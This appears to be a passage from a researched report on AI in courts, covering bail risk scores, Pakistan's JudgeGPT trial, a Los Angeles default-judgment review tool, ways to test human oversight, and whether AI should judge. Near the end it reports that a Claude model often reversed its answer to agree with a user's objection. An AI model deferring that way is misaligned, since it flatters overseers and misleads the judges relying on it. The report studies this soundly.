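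Ranking individual judges is not yet realistic. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges did worse than the algorithm, but their estimates for each judge were generally too imprecise to tell with confidence whether that judge was good or bad. A chief judge who used these estimates to discipline judges would punish some of them for bad luck.

### What researchers have not tested

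Most evidence on how judges use risk scores comes from a few American courts and a few simple scorecards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. The meta-analysis rated the strength of the evidence as low because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Laboratory experiments are better controlled but use ordinary people instead of judges. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

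The review also calls for research on what makes a judge defer or override, including workload and habits of thought. Workload matters most for courts that buy these tools to save time. Other research on automation bias suggests that busy people respond to advice differently, but the Dane County trial varied only whether the commissioner saw the score, not how much time the commissioner had for each hearing. The trial therefore did not test what happens when a court introduces a score and shortens its hearings at the same time.

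## Evidence on how judges use generative AI

Researchers can study a risk score by comparing it with the judge's decision. Generative AI is harder to study because it can influence a ruling through an answer to a question, a summary or a paragraph of reasoning. Surveys of how often judges use it reveal little about what they ask it. A large experiment in Pakistan let researchers read judges' actual requests, and a smaller study in Los Angeles measured how well people review an AI tool's findings. Together with experiments outside the courts, these studies provide some evidence on how judges can avoid approving AI output without properly checking it.

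### The experiment in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the EU. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested whether a chatbot called JudgeGPT could help Pakistani trial judges. They built it with the country's judicial academy, using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches 128,292 rulings and 943 statutes and gives the model the ten passages that match best. The model writes an answer with footnotes that link to the sources.

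About half of the country's trial judges volunteered, 1,559 in all, from 118 district courts. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The groups were unequal in size because the judiciary wanted as many judges as possible to have the full package.

| What the judges received | Judges | Logins per judge after 40 weeks | Prompts per judge after 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | Nearly 60 | Over 200 |
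| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | About 20 | Under 50 |
| The general course only | 182 | No access | No access |

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with exercises in research, summarising and drafting. It taught judges to check answers against the sources and warned them that broad legal questions were especially likely to produce hallucinations. Judges who had access to JudgeGPT but not this training used the tool much less.

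In a later survey, 55% of judges in the third group said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week, and the share among trained judges was about 13 percentage points higher. The experiment therefore compares a purpose-built tool and training with whatever chatbots judges were already using, rather than with no AI use.

### Faster courts, but by how much?

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that training a fifth of a district's judges, the median share, increased the number of cases the district resolved by 1,848 a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Court records cover whole districts, so the researchers compared districts where many judges were in the first group trained, in March 2024, with districts where few were. Each district's share of judges in that group depended partly on random assignment and partly on how many had volunteered. Districts with more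 volunteers might have resolved more cases even without the training, although the researchers found no clear differences between the districts beforehand. They also had only one year of records after the training began.

The estimated 6.3% increase is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each of them resolved almost a third more cases. Yet trained judges sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week, while judges in the study reported deciding more than 25 cases a week. The paper's summary statistics also list values as high as 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, although a share cannot exceed 1. If the main calculation used those values, the 6.3% figure could be badly wrong. Another calculation, using the number of trained judges, also produced an increase, but with much more uncertainty.

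Trained judges did not report working longer hours, so if they did resolve more cases, they spent less time on each. This is harmless if JudgeGPT saved them typing, but not if it replaced reading the file. The study did not measure how judges divided their time within a case or how many of the tool's mistakes they caught.

The evidence on the quality of rulings is reassuring but limited. Appeals, which average about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, fell slightly in districts with more trained judges. But losing parties may not know that the judge relied on a chatbot, and it will take years to learn whether higher courts overturn more of these rulings. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the course. The model chose the later ruling 59% of the time for trained judges and 42% for the third group. Two Pakistani lawyers reviewed a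 sample, and their choices matched the model's in 71% of the pairs that neither side rated a tie, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

The analysis covered only 259 judges, so chance could explain the difference in quality. The judges had submitted the rulings themselves as coursework. Text quality is also an indirect measure of oversight. A detector classified more of the trained judges' text as AI-written, so a ruling may have improved because the judge thought harder or because the chatbot writes well.

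### How often judges handed over the decision

To measure delegation, Mehmood and colleagues had a language model classify each conversation by the judge's main intention, using the judge's prompts but not JudgeGPT's answers. Nearly 60% of requests were for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text. Another fifth were "substantive AI delegation", in which the judge supplied the facts and asked the tool to decide, reason or write the order with little guidance. For example, one judge described two brothers' dispute over their father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

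In the burglary example, the prompt "I am releasing him because the summons went to an old address; draft the order" would count as a task the judge had specified, while "Here is the file; should he get bail?" would count as delegation.

AI did not necessarily decide a fifth of the cases. The logs record what judges requested but not what they did with the answers, and the classifier could mislabel requests. A judge who had already reached a decision might type only the facts to get an independent second opinion, and the classifier would label this as delegation. Another might request an order granting bail based on a hunch, and the classifier would treat her reasons as already worked out. A fifth is still a notable share for a group in which most judges had taken a course on responsible use.

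Training led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and ask fewer broad legal questions. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, it also made them more likely to decide for themselves first and use AI only to write up their reasoning. The same order of work helped the South African arbitrator's award survive.

But trained judges also used JudgeGPT at least four times as much. If a fifth of every judge's prompts were delegation, a trained judge would have made about 40 such requests in 40 weeks, compared with at most 10 for an untrained judge. Training would have to cut the share by at least three-quarters to keep the number from rising. A court that wants to limit delegation should track the number of these requests as well as their share.

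GPT-4 predates the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, so The Decoder expects productivity gains from newer models to be at least as large. Newer models may also weaken the case for steering judges away from using AI for legal questions. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT on a case that researchers had previously given to human judges and found no typical hallucinations or logical errors in GPT's legal reasons. But more reliable answers could also increase delegation, since a judge who has found the tool right for months has less reason to check it and more reason to ask it how to decide the case. The Pakistani figures on delegation may not hold for current models.

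### Reviewing default judgments in Los Angeles

A default judgment is a ruling made for the claimant because the other side never responded. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff are often the only people who might notice a defective claim. Staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases a year. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

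*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have required corrections first. These errors occurred without the researchers' AI tool, which shows that ordinary human review can also become a formality.

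The researchers then built a tool with the court's judges and attorneys. It checks seven requirements, including whether the claim is within the four-year time limit, whether sworn evidence supports the amount, and whether the company has documented each sale of the debt. For each requirement, the software retrieves the most relevant pages and a language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables. Other software looks for those passages in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on its original page.

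This design prevents the tool from supporting a recommendation with an invented quotation, but it doesn't prevent omissions. The files average about 55 pages, and the tool retrieves either four or ten pages for each requirement. If the decisive letter is on a page the tool didn't retrieve, the recommendation can be wrong even if every link is accurate.

The researchers tested the tool on 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each. Half of the students, chosen at random, saw the tool's recommendations. The table shows how often each group, and the tool alone, reached the right answer.

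| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

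Students with the tool were correct 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it and took 26% less time per requirement. Reviewing all seven requirements would therefore take a little over four minutes instead of nearly six. The court's attorneys have slightly less time than that for a longer list of checks.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the tool. Averaged over the seven requirements, the tool was wrong about 7% of the time, and human review reduced this to about 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the tool's mistakes. For both findings to be true, the students must also have overturned correct recommendations in more than two of every 100 checks. For the last requirement in the table, human review made the results slightly worse.

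The average also doesn't show the results that matter most to debtors. In 18 of the reviews, the company had asked for more than its complaint allowed. Students with the tool caught 17 of these and students without it caught 11, though those with the tool also rejected slightly more valid requests. In the 11 reviews where the defect should have prevented judgment altogether, students with the tool caught nine and students without it caught eight.

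The trial used students rather than judges or court staff, lasted only four hours, and allowed up to ten minutes per case. Staff who use the tool every day for months may trust it too much, or learn where it tends to fail. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court to find out. Even that study will mostly test factual checks rather than discretionary decisions such as bail.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

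In two experiments with 7,651 participants, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found that people considered an algorithm's decision less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. Courts therefore cannot rely on the public to notice weak review and need to test whether their review procedures work.

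A judge can decide provisionally before seeing the AI's suggestion. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this procedure in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain each read three criminal cases and received an assessment of guilt that supposedly came from AI. In one case, the assessment contradicted the witness statements. When the assessment was wrong, 66% of participants who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

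People who had judged the case before seeing the AI's assessment lost much of this advantage once they saw it and could reconsider. Only 43% then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% among people who saw the assessment from the start. Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment. Many chose "medium" probability of guilt, which suggests that the AI made them unsure rather than leading them to defer to it. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer cases, also found that people's judgments shifted towards a wrong assessment when they saw it first.

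A judge should therefore write down her provisional view and change it only if the AI points to something in the record that she missed. Otherwise she may drop a good decision just because the AI disagreed. This stricter rule is a reasonable inference from the experiment, but the researchers did not test it. The rule should not stop her from changing her mind for a good reason, because when the AI was right, people who saw its assessment first did better than people who judged without it.

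No direct evidence yet shows that this order of work improves judges' decisions. The Pakistani training encouraged it but did not test it separately from the other lessons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments showing that judges are susceptible to anchoring, which is a reason to expect some benefit. They also list confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, so writing down a view could make a judge defend it. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), the American magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell proposes that AI systems record a judge's first instinct and show it to her later, but warns that a poorly designed prompt could harden that instinct and wants the design validated.

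At 30 seconds for each of 40 bail hearings, writing the note would add only 20 minutes to the day. The judge must also read enough of the file to form a view, which takes longer and uses up much of the time an AI summary would save. She can still save time on drafting. Software that only checks a finished draft makes this order of work automatic, and the EU's AI Act may exempt such software from its high-risk duties.

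### Linking the output to the record

Links make checking faster, and the Los Angeles results suggest that people can use them well. But the trial compared a tool with links to no tool, so it does not show how much the links contributed. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with 206 law students that comes closer to showing this. Highlighting the relevant parts of a legal complaint cut the time students needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

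An explanation of the AI's reasoning is a poor substitute for a link to the source. Studies cited by Worledge and colleagues found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong recommendations, whereas evidence they can check may reduce this reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify and that explanations do not reliably help.

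JudgeGPT's footnotes also let judges open its sources, but the Pakistani experiment did not compare answers with and without footnotes, so the effect of links on judges' error rates remains untested. Links should save time in checking a specific fact but not in finding omissions. In Los Angeles, the researchers' assistants needed 14 minutes to review a case thoroughly. A court that considers only the time links save will underestimate how long proper review takes.

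### Giving reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

If judges had to give a short reason for every decision, whether or not they followed the AI, overriding it would no longer be harder than following it. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* quotes a researcher who wants judges to pause and reconsider when they depart from AI advice, partly because such departures had disadvantaged Black offenders. The concern is legitimate, but a pause that applies only to departures also discourages good departures. The Council of Europe's rule that judges need not justify an override doesn't make them think before agreeing.

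The design of the screen matters too. Agudo and colleagues modelled theirs on RisCanvi, a Spanish system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials can confirm RisCanvi's assessment with one click, but changing it takes an extra step. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it labels high risk reoffend. The extra step may be only a small part of why they agree so often. In the Los Angeles trial, by contrast, students had to mark each item "satisfied" or "not satisfied" themselves, so agreeing took as much effort as disagreeing.

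Researchers do not appear to have tested two-sided reasons on judges. Full explanations, at five minutes each, would also take 200 minutes of a day with 40 hearings, and tired judges would soon start copying standard phrases or asking the AI to write the explanations. It might be better to require one line giving the deciding fact and its page number. For the burglary suspect, the judge could write "summons sent to old address, page 12". At 30 seconds a case, this would take 20 minutes a day, and someone else could check whether page 12 supports the reason.

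### Auditing a sample of decisions

The Los Angeles audit is good evidence that checking finished cases can reveal errors that nobody would otherwise report. The researchers sampled 92 requests without regard to the outcome. The court had refused none of them, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Because the defendants were absent, they were unlikely to point these defects out.

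It is unknown whether regular audits would make judges better at reviewing AI output. The Los Angeles study did not test whether staff reviewed cases more carefully after learning the results, and the Pakistani study did not return its quality scores to judges to see whether the judges improved.

The researchers' method was thorough but time-consuming. Three assistants independently reviewed each case, at about 14 minutes per review, for a total of more than 130 hours. A smaller audit is feasible. One person auditing 1% of the court's 30,000 annual requests would need about 70 hours a year, compared with roughly 2,000 hours for the ordinary four-minute reviews. The sample should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, because an audit of overrides alone would miss wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted.

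Audits of judicial discretion would be less reliable. In the Pakistani study, when both lawyers preferred one ruling in a pair, they disagreed about which was better 27% of the time. An auditor should therefore not mark a bail decision as wrong merely because she would have decided differently. She can check whether the judge considered the letter about the old address and whether the order describes it accurately. The auditor should be another judge, so that the audit does not give officials influence over rulings.

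### Planting errors to test vigilance

An experiment in medicine shows how many planted errors reviewers can miss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

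Professional experience may therefore offer judges some protection, but probably not enough. The radiologists' exact figures do not apply to courts, partly because so many of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong. The experiment shows that planted errors can measure vigilance, but it does not show that regular tests improve it. Researchers do not appear to have tested judges with planted errors in AI drafts.

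Tests that plant errors in drafts must use practice files, or software that stops a faulty order from taking effect. They also take time to produce useful results. If one in every 50 drafts contained a planted error and a judge reviewed 40 drafts a day, she would need 25 working days to see 20 planted errors. If she caught 16 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The court should therefore combine results from many judges to evaluate the procedure instead of ranking individuals. The extra reviewing would add only about 2% to the workload, but someone would also have to write convincing errors.

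Planting too many errors could teach judges to reject correct output, which was already a problem in Los Angeles. Having no planted errors may also become a problem as the tools improve, because a judge who sees one genuine mistake in 1,000 drafts gets almost no practice at finding mistakes. She will probably stop reading the drafts and approve them for weeks before anyone notices.

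## Should the final decision stay with a human judge?

Better tools and procedures can help judges decide well, but there must be some other reason to leave the decision to them. If software became better than most judges at predicting, applying precedent and writing reasons, the law could still require a human judge in every case or only in some, or it could let the parties choose. The arguments for each option depend both on how well judges and machines perform and on what a court owes the people before it.

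### Judging as a human task

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, made the traditional case for human judges in The Daily Telegraph in June 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he welcomes AI for working through the mass of documents in a complex fraud case, but calls judging "an inherently human business". He argues that a machine cannot empathise with people, and that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses are part of the work. He also expects losing parties to be less willing to accept a ruling that seems to come from a machine.

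Empathy can help a judge understand the facts. In the burglary case, a judge who has moved house knows how easily a letter gets lost, and she can imagine what three weeks in jail would do to a 22-year-old's job. According to *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes argued in 2018 that AI judges could not respond as well to the emotions behind a dispute because they lack empathy. Neilson (2026) reports in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* that Peter Quinlan, the chief justice of Western Australia, had AI rewrite his favourite poem as lyrics in the style of Taylor Swift and Nick Cave. Quinlan concluded that AI's lack of conscious experience could make law "inhuman".

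Judges feel empathy unevenly. A judge who has moved house may understand the lost letter but have no idea what it is like to have no fixed address. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study chose whom to release less well than a simple scorecard would have, so their impressions did not make up for their mistakes. A language model might also flag the old address as significant without feeling anything. If empathy matters only because it leads to better decisions, researchers can test whether it does, and human judges might do worse than AI.

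Other arguments for human judges do not depend on their being perceptive. A review of *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses the argument that in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice should also be someone the law could apply to. A judge who jails a burglar is subject to the same burglary law, and so is her son. Software would not be, however accurate it became. But this cannot be a strict requirement, because judges who are citizens decide deportation cases even though nobody could deport them. It is more convincing as an ideal that courts should approach where they can.

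Another reason to leave the final decision with a human judge is accountability. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, argues that people who are equal citizens can accept public power over them only if someone is accountable for it, and that AI decisions would remove that accountability. One could reply that the law deliberately makes judges hard to remove and usually protects them from being sued over their rulings. A government could hold a named official responsible for an AI court's mistakes, which might give defendants more accountability than they get now.

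But that official would be accountable for the system, not for the decision to detain this man. She or her supplier could also change thousands of rulings at once by adjusting the model, whereas someone trying to corrupt a thousand judges would have to approach each one, and some would report it. This is perhaps the best argument for human judges, because it applies even to an excellent machine and matters more as courts rely more on AI. It is less persuasive if the judges all sign whatever the same model drafts.

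Finally, a hearing gives the defendant a person to talk to, which Justice Opperman's reasoning in *FJL v TGO* treats as part of the right to a court. Software can do part of what a hearing is for, because it can respond to what a defendant says and may change its answer. But a judge has to face the defendant when refusing him, and software cannot reproduce that. Some defendants would value this a great deal, while others would happily give it up for a better chance of release.

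Anyone who defends human judging on these grounds should want judges to do more than sign decisions. In *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, Kralik (2026), a retired judge, argues that judges must personally read the key pleadings and evidence, evaluate the law and the credibility of witnesses, and reason through and write the essential parts of their decisions. A bail judge with seven and a half minutes for each hearing can do little of this, with or without AI.

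### Judging by results

The opposing view is that a defendant needs the right decision more than a human one. In November 2026 the lawyer Zoe McCallum argued for preferring Claude, Anthropic's AI, as a judge. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, summarises the case for AI, which is that it knows the law thoroughly, invents far less than it used to, is less biased than people and judges the same way at any time of day. Downes replies that people sense far more about why others act as they do than they can put into words. That is probably true, but a judge's unspoken impressions include her reactions to a defendant's slouch as well as to his remorse, and she cannot easily separate them.

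In the best-known direct comparison, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had previously given to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. The case was based on a real one from the Yugoslav wars. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the troops who committed them. He appealed, arguing that he had not specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

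The experiment varied the precedent and the commander's attitude after the war. Some participants received a precedent under which the prosecution did not have to prove specific direction, which supported the conviction, and others received one under which it did. The commander either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude had little or no legal bearing on his guilt. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The shares in the table are derived from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

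| Precedent and commander | Judges who upheld the conviction | GPT-4o | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction, sympathetic | 40% | 100% | 91% |
| Supports conviction, unsympathetic | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Opposes conviction, sympathetic | 83% | 80% | 60% |
| Opposes conviction, unsympathetic | 88% | 72% | 61% |

Precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the reverse pattern. When the commander was sympathetic, the judges were more likely to uphold the conviction if precedent opposed it. No theory of judging explains this result, and it is probably chance, since each row of the table contains only about six to ten judges.

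The evidence that GPT-4o follows the law is also limited. When precedent favoured overturning the conviction, the model still upheld it 76% of the time. This was not necessarily wrong, because the precedents were persuasive rather than binding, but Posner and Saran suspect that the model was biased towards agreeing with the lower court.

Three judges overturned the conviction although their written reasons suggested that they meant to uphold it. GPT-4o did not make this mistake. The judges had an hour to read a long file and decide. They overturned the conviction only about eight times in all, so some of their apparent leniency may have come from confusion.

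None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons. This is a problem for anyone who relies on written reasons to check what influenced a decision, because judges can omit such an influence, or fail to notice it, even when they don't use AI.

### Whether an AI model can show mercy on request

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o now often mentioned the commander's work for reconciliation in its reasons, but dismissed it. They also gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about whether starving cavers who ate a companion committed murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would overturn the sympathetic commander's conviction and that one would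 be unable to decide. When they told it to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

So the model could describe a more flexible judge but did not act like one. Posner and Saran suggest that it had learned the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply rules, because that account is so common in the texts AI models are trained on. This bias may be correctable, and some later models did respond to sympathy. But 12 of 14 further tests with different models and settings still produced decisions closer to the students' than to the judges'.

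Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents. But by their own account, those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which the model received in full.

### Better judging or missing discretion?

The follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary case and GPT-5. A driver from one state had seriously injured his passenger in another, and the court had assessed her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Under Kansas law she could recover only $250,000 of that, while Nebraska law had no cap. The 61 federal judges who had taken part in the original experiment had to choose which state's law applied.

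Some judges were told to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which always applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others were told to apply South Dakota's more flexible test, which looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers treated the state where both parties lived as the right answer under that test. By this measure, GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs, while the judges were right 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the more sympathetic party.

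The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the designers read the law as requiring it in 46%. In the South Dakota cases, this may have been a legitimate use of discretion. Posner and Saran doubt that the state's test allows only one answer, and some judges gave plausible reasons for choosing the place of the accident. If the test does allow more than one answer, the 52% figure understates how often judges followed the law.

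Wyoming's rule leaves no such room, so it is the fairer test. The judges followed it about 77% of the time, averaged over the versions of the case, compared with about 45% for the supposed answer in South Dakota. Nearly a quarter of the Wyoming decisions broke a clear rule. Barak defines discretion as a choice between lawful alternatives, so these judges were not exercising it. Some may have made a mistake, while others may have decided that full compensation mattered more than the rule.

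Legal realists, who study what influences judges besides legal rules, might defend the second group. Posner and Saran themselves argue that judges who depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result can prevent injustice and keep the public's confidence in the law. But the driver loses what the passenger gains, and the driver was entitled to rely on the rule too. A judge who thinks a damages cap is unjust can say so in her ruling and leave the legislature to change it, or consider whether the constitution allows it. If she instead applies the wrong state's law without admitting it, an appeal court has much less to examine.

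Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that GPT-4o was the better judge in the war crimes case. They argue that it decided like the students, so anyone who prefers it must also think that students make better judges than experienced professionals. This does not follow, because students could be better at following precedent in a written exercise and much worse at questioning a witness or running a trial. Professionals could therefore be better judges overall even if departing from precedent is not part of good judging.

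Both experiments therefore support using AI to identify what the law requires, at least when the facts are settled. They provide little evidence about decisions such as bail, in which the law requires the judge to weigh the circumstances of each case. Remorse can lawfully reduce a sentence, even though it is irrelevant to whether a commander aided a crime. A perfect score on the Wyoming rule is not evidence that a model would use discretion well. To test that, researchers would have to give it cases with several lawful outcomes and see whether it distinguishes between defendants for good reasons.

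Consistency also has a drawback in such cases. Posner and Saran note that human judges have different philosophies, and that a single model may be unable to replace this variety. When judges disagree, appeal courts can see where the law is unsettled. But the same variety means that the burglary suspect's freedom depends partly on which judge is on duty.

Posner and Saran propose only that AI might decide low-stakes disputes where the rules are mechanical and people broadly accept applying them that way, with human judges reviewing its decisions. Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath are also looking for the parts of a court's work that could use strong models without violating due process, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026). Under either approach, someone would need to notice when a case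 that looks mechanical isn't. For example, the letter about the old address changes the question from whether the man missed a hearing to why he missed it.

### How far advocates can sway an AI judge

A judge has to be open to persuasion, or hearing the parties would be pointless, but she should not simply side with whoever has the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how easily AI models are persuaded. An early version appeared online in April 2026. When the researchers presented their results at a conference that June, the Irish judiciary was preparing new guidance on AI for lawyers and parties (The Irish Times, *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*, 2026).

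Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of differing ability wrote short arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups, including some of the same models, then acted as judges. Each received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, and named a winner. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so having better cases could not explain why an advocate kept winning.

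They measured a judge's persuadability with a simple formula:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates, and *n* is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one wins 75 of 100 cases and the other wins 25, the score is 0.25, meaning that the stronger advocate's win rate was 25 percentage points above the 50% expected if advocacy made no difference. A score of zero means that they won equally often.

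Every AI judge was persuadable. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time, with the highest figure coming from a DeepSeek model. For the large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the range was about 66% to 79%, which is still a large advantage given that the facts and the law had not changed.

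A low persuadability score can also mean that an AI judge cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. The smallest OpenAI model was among the least persuadable, but it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. The large commercial models did so in 11% to 18% of cases. Even those rates are hard to accept in a court, where the order of the arguments should not decide who wins.

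Advocates did slightly better when they had seen the arguments from the real case, which suggests that the AI judges responded to legal content, as they should, and not only to style. But two law graduates who compared the advocates' arguments did not share the AI judges' low opinion of the weakest advocate. The two graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are not a very reliable standard.

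The study's biggest gap is that it did not test human judges for comparison. A skilled barrister may sway them just as much, and Suttle accepts that nobody knows whether human judges or the models are easier to persuade. The study also used short written arguments on difficult appeals, so its figures do not apply to a routine debt claim. It does rule out the idea that replacing judges with AI would remove the advantage of good representation. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* quotes Suttle's conclusion that courts cannot treat the models as "objective analysts of law or facts".

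AI could narrow or widen this advantage. All four advocates were commercial AI models, so a poor defendant with a good chatbot might argue nearly as well as a bank. But a rich party could also test fifty drafts on a copy of the AI judge and file the one that won most often, which nobody can do with a human judge.

Another test in the study matters even if a human keeps the final decision. Suttle and Lillis asked models to decide a case without hearing arguments, then gave them an argument for the other side. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when the argument appeared in a fresh conversation, but 55% of the time when it came as a reply to the model's earlier answer. OpenAI's and Google's leading models did not show this large shift. A judge who objects to a tool's suggestion may therefore think her objection was good when the tool changed its answer only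 to agree with her.

### Oversight as false comfort

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that letting AI advise and a human decide, a common proposal for dealing with AI's mistakes, often makes matters worse. Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. The policies relied on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggested that people generally cannot do this.

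In Green's view, oversight policies then do harm by making faulty tools look safe. An agency can adopt an algorithm it could not justify using without oversight, because an official will supposedly catch the errors. If someone is harmed, the supplier can say the tool only gave advice, and the agency can blame the official. The judge in the burglary case would be responsible for a score she did not choose and could not examine.

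Later evidence from courts supports part of this. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic study overrode their tool badly, and Pakistani judges handed over the decision or its reasoning in about a fifth of their requests to their chatbot. But the commissioners in Dane County did better than their tool would have done alone, and the Los Angeles students caught most of their tool's mistakes. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, but a court cannot assume its judges will do so successfully until it has checked.

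Green therefore proposes that an institution that wants to use an algorithm should first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review this justification, and a democratic process should approve it before the institution adopts the tool. A court that wanted a bail score would have to show that its judges decide better with the score than without it. Dane County, by contrast, adopted its score for general use before its trial had produced final results.

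This proposal rightly places the burden of proof on the court, which can run a trial of the tool when the defendant cannot. But suppliers update language models often, so a trial that ends in March may have tested a version that is no longer available in June. A demand for evidence could also protect bad existing practice. In Los Angeles, unaided review had let defective debt claims through, and every month spent testing a better procedure would have left debtors exposed to them. A fair evaluation would compare the tool with what the court does now and hold both to the same standard.

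Democratic approval is also awkward for courts, because a government that approves judges' software gains some influence over the judges. Justice Opperman emphasised that the judiciary should control the development, procurement and use of its AI systems, according to Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026). To combine democratic approval with judicial control, the legislature could decide which kinds of decision may use AI, while judges test the systems and publish the results.

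Experiments by Chen and colleagues on sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions support Green's concern about false comfort. Even minimal human review removed the gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and people, though the effect varied by group. The gap closed completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals.

Supporters of human judges can cite this as evidence that human authority matters to people. It fits Lord Sumption's prediction that people will accept a machine's ruling less readily than a human's, and it suggests that courts can use AI without losing public trust if a judge remains in charge. A defendant who considers the procedure fair may also be more willing to obey the ruling.

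The same finding is alarming because people gave nearly empty oversight as much credit as real oversight. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where nominal review makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. A court that could win public approval by adding a signature would have little reason to pay for the reading time that real review requires. Lord Sumption's argument from public acceptance is therefore a weak ground for requiring serious oversight, since nominal review would produce most of the same acceptance.

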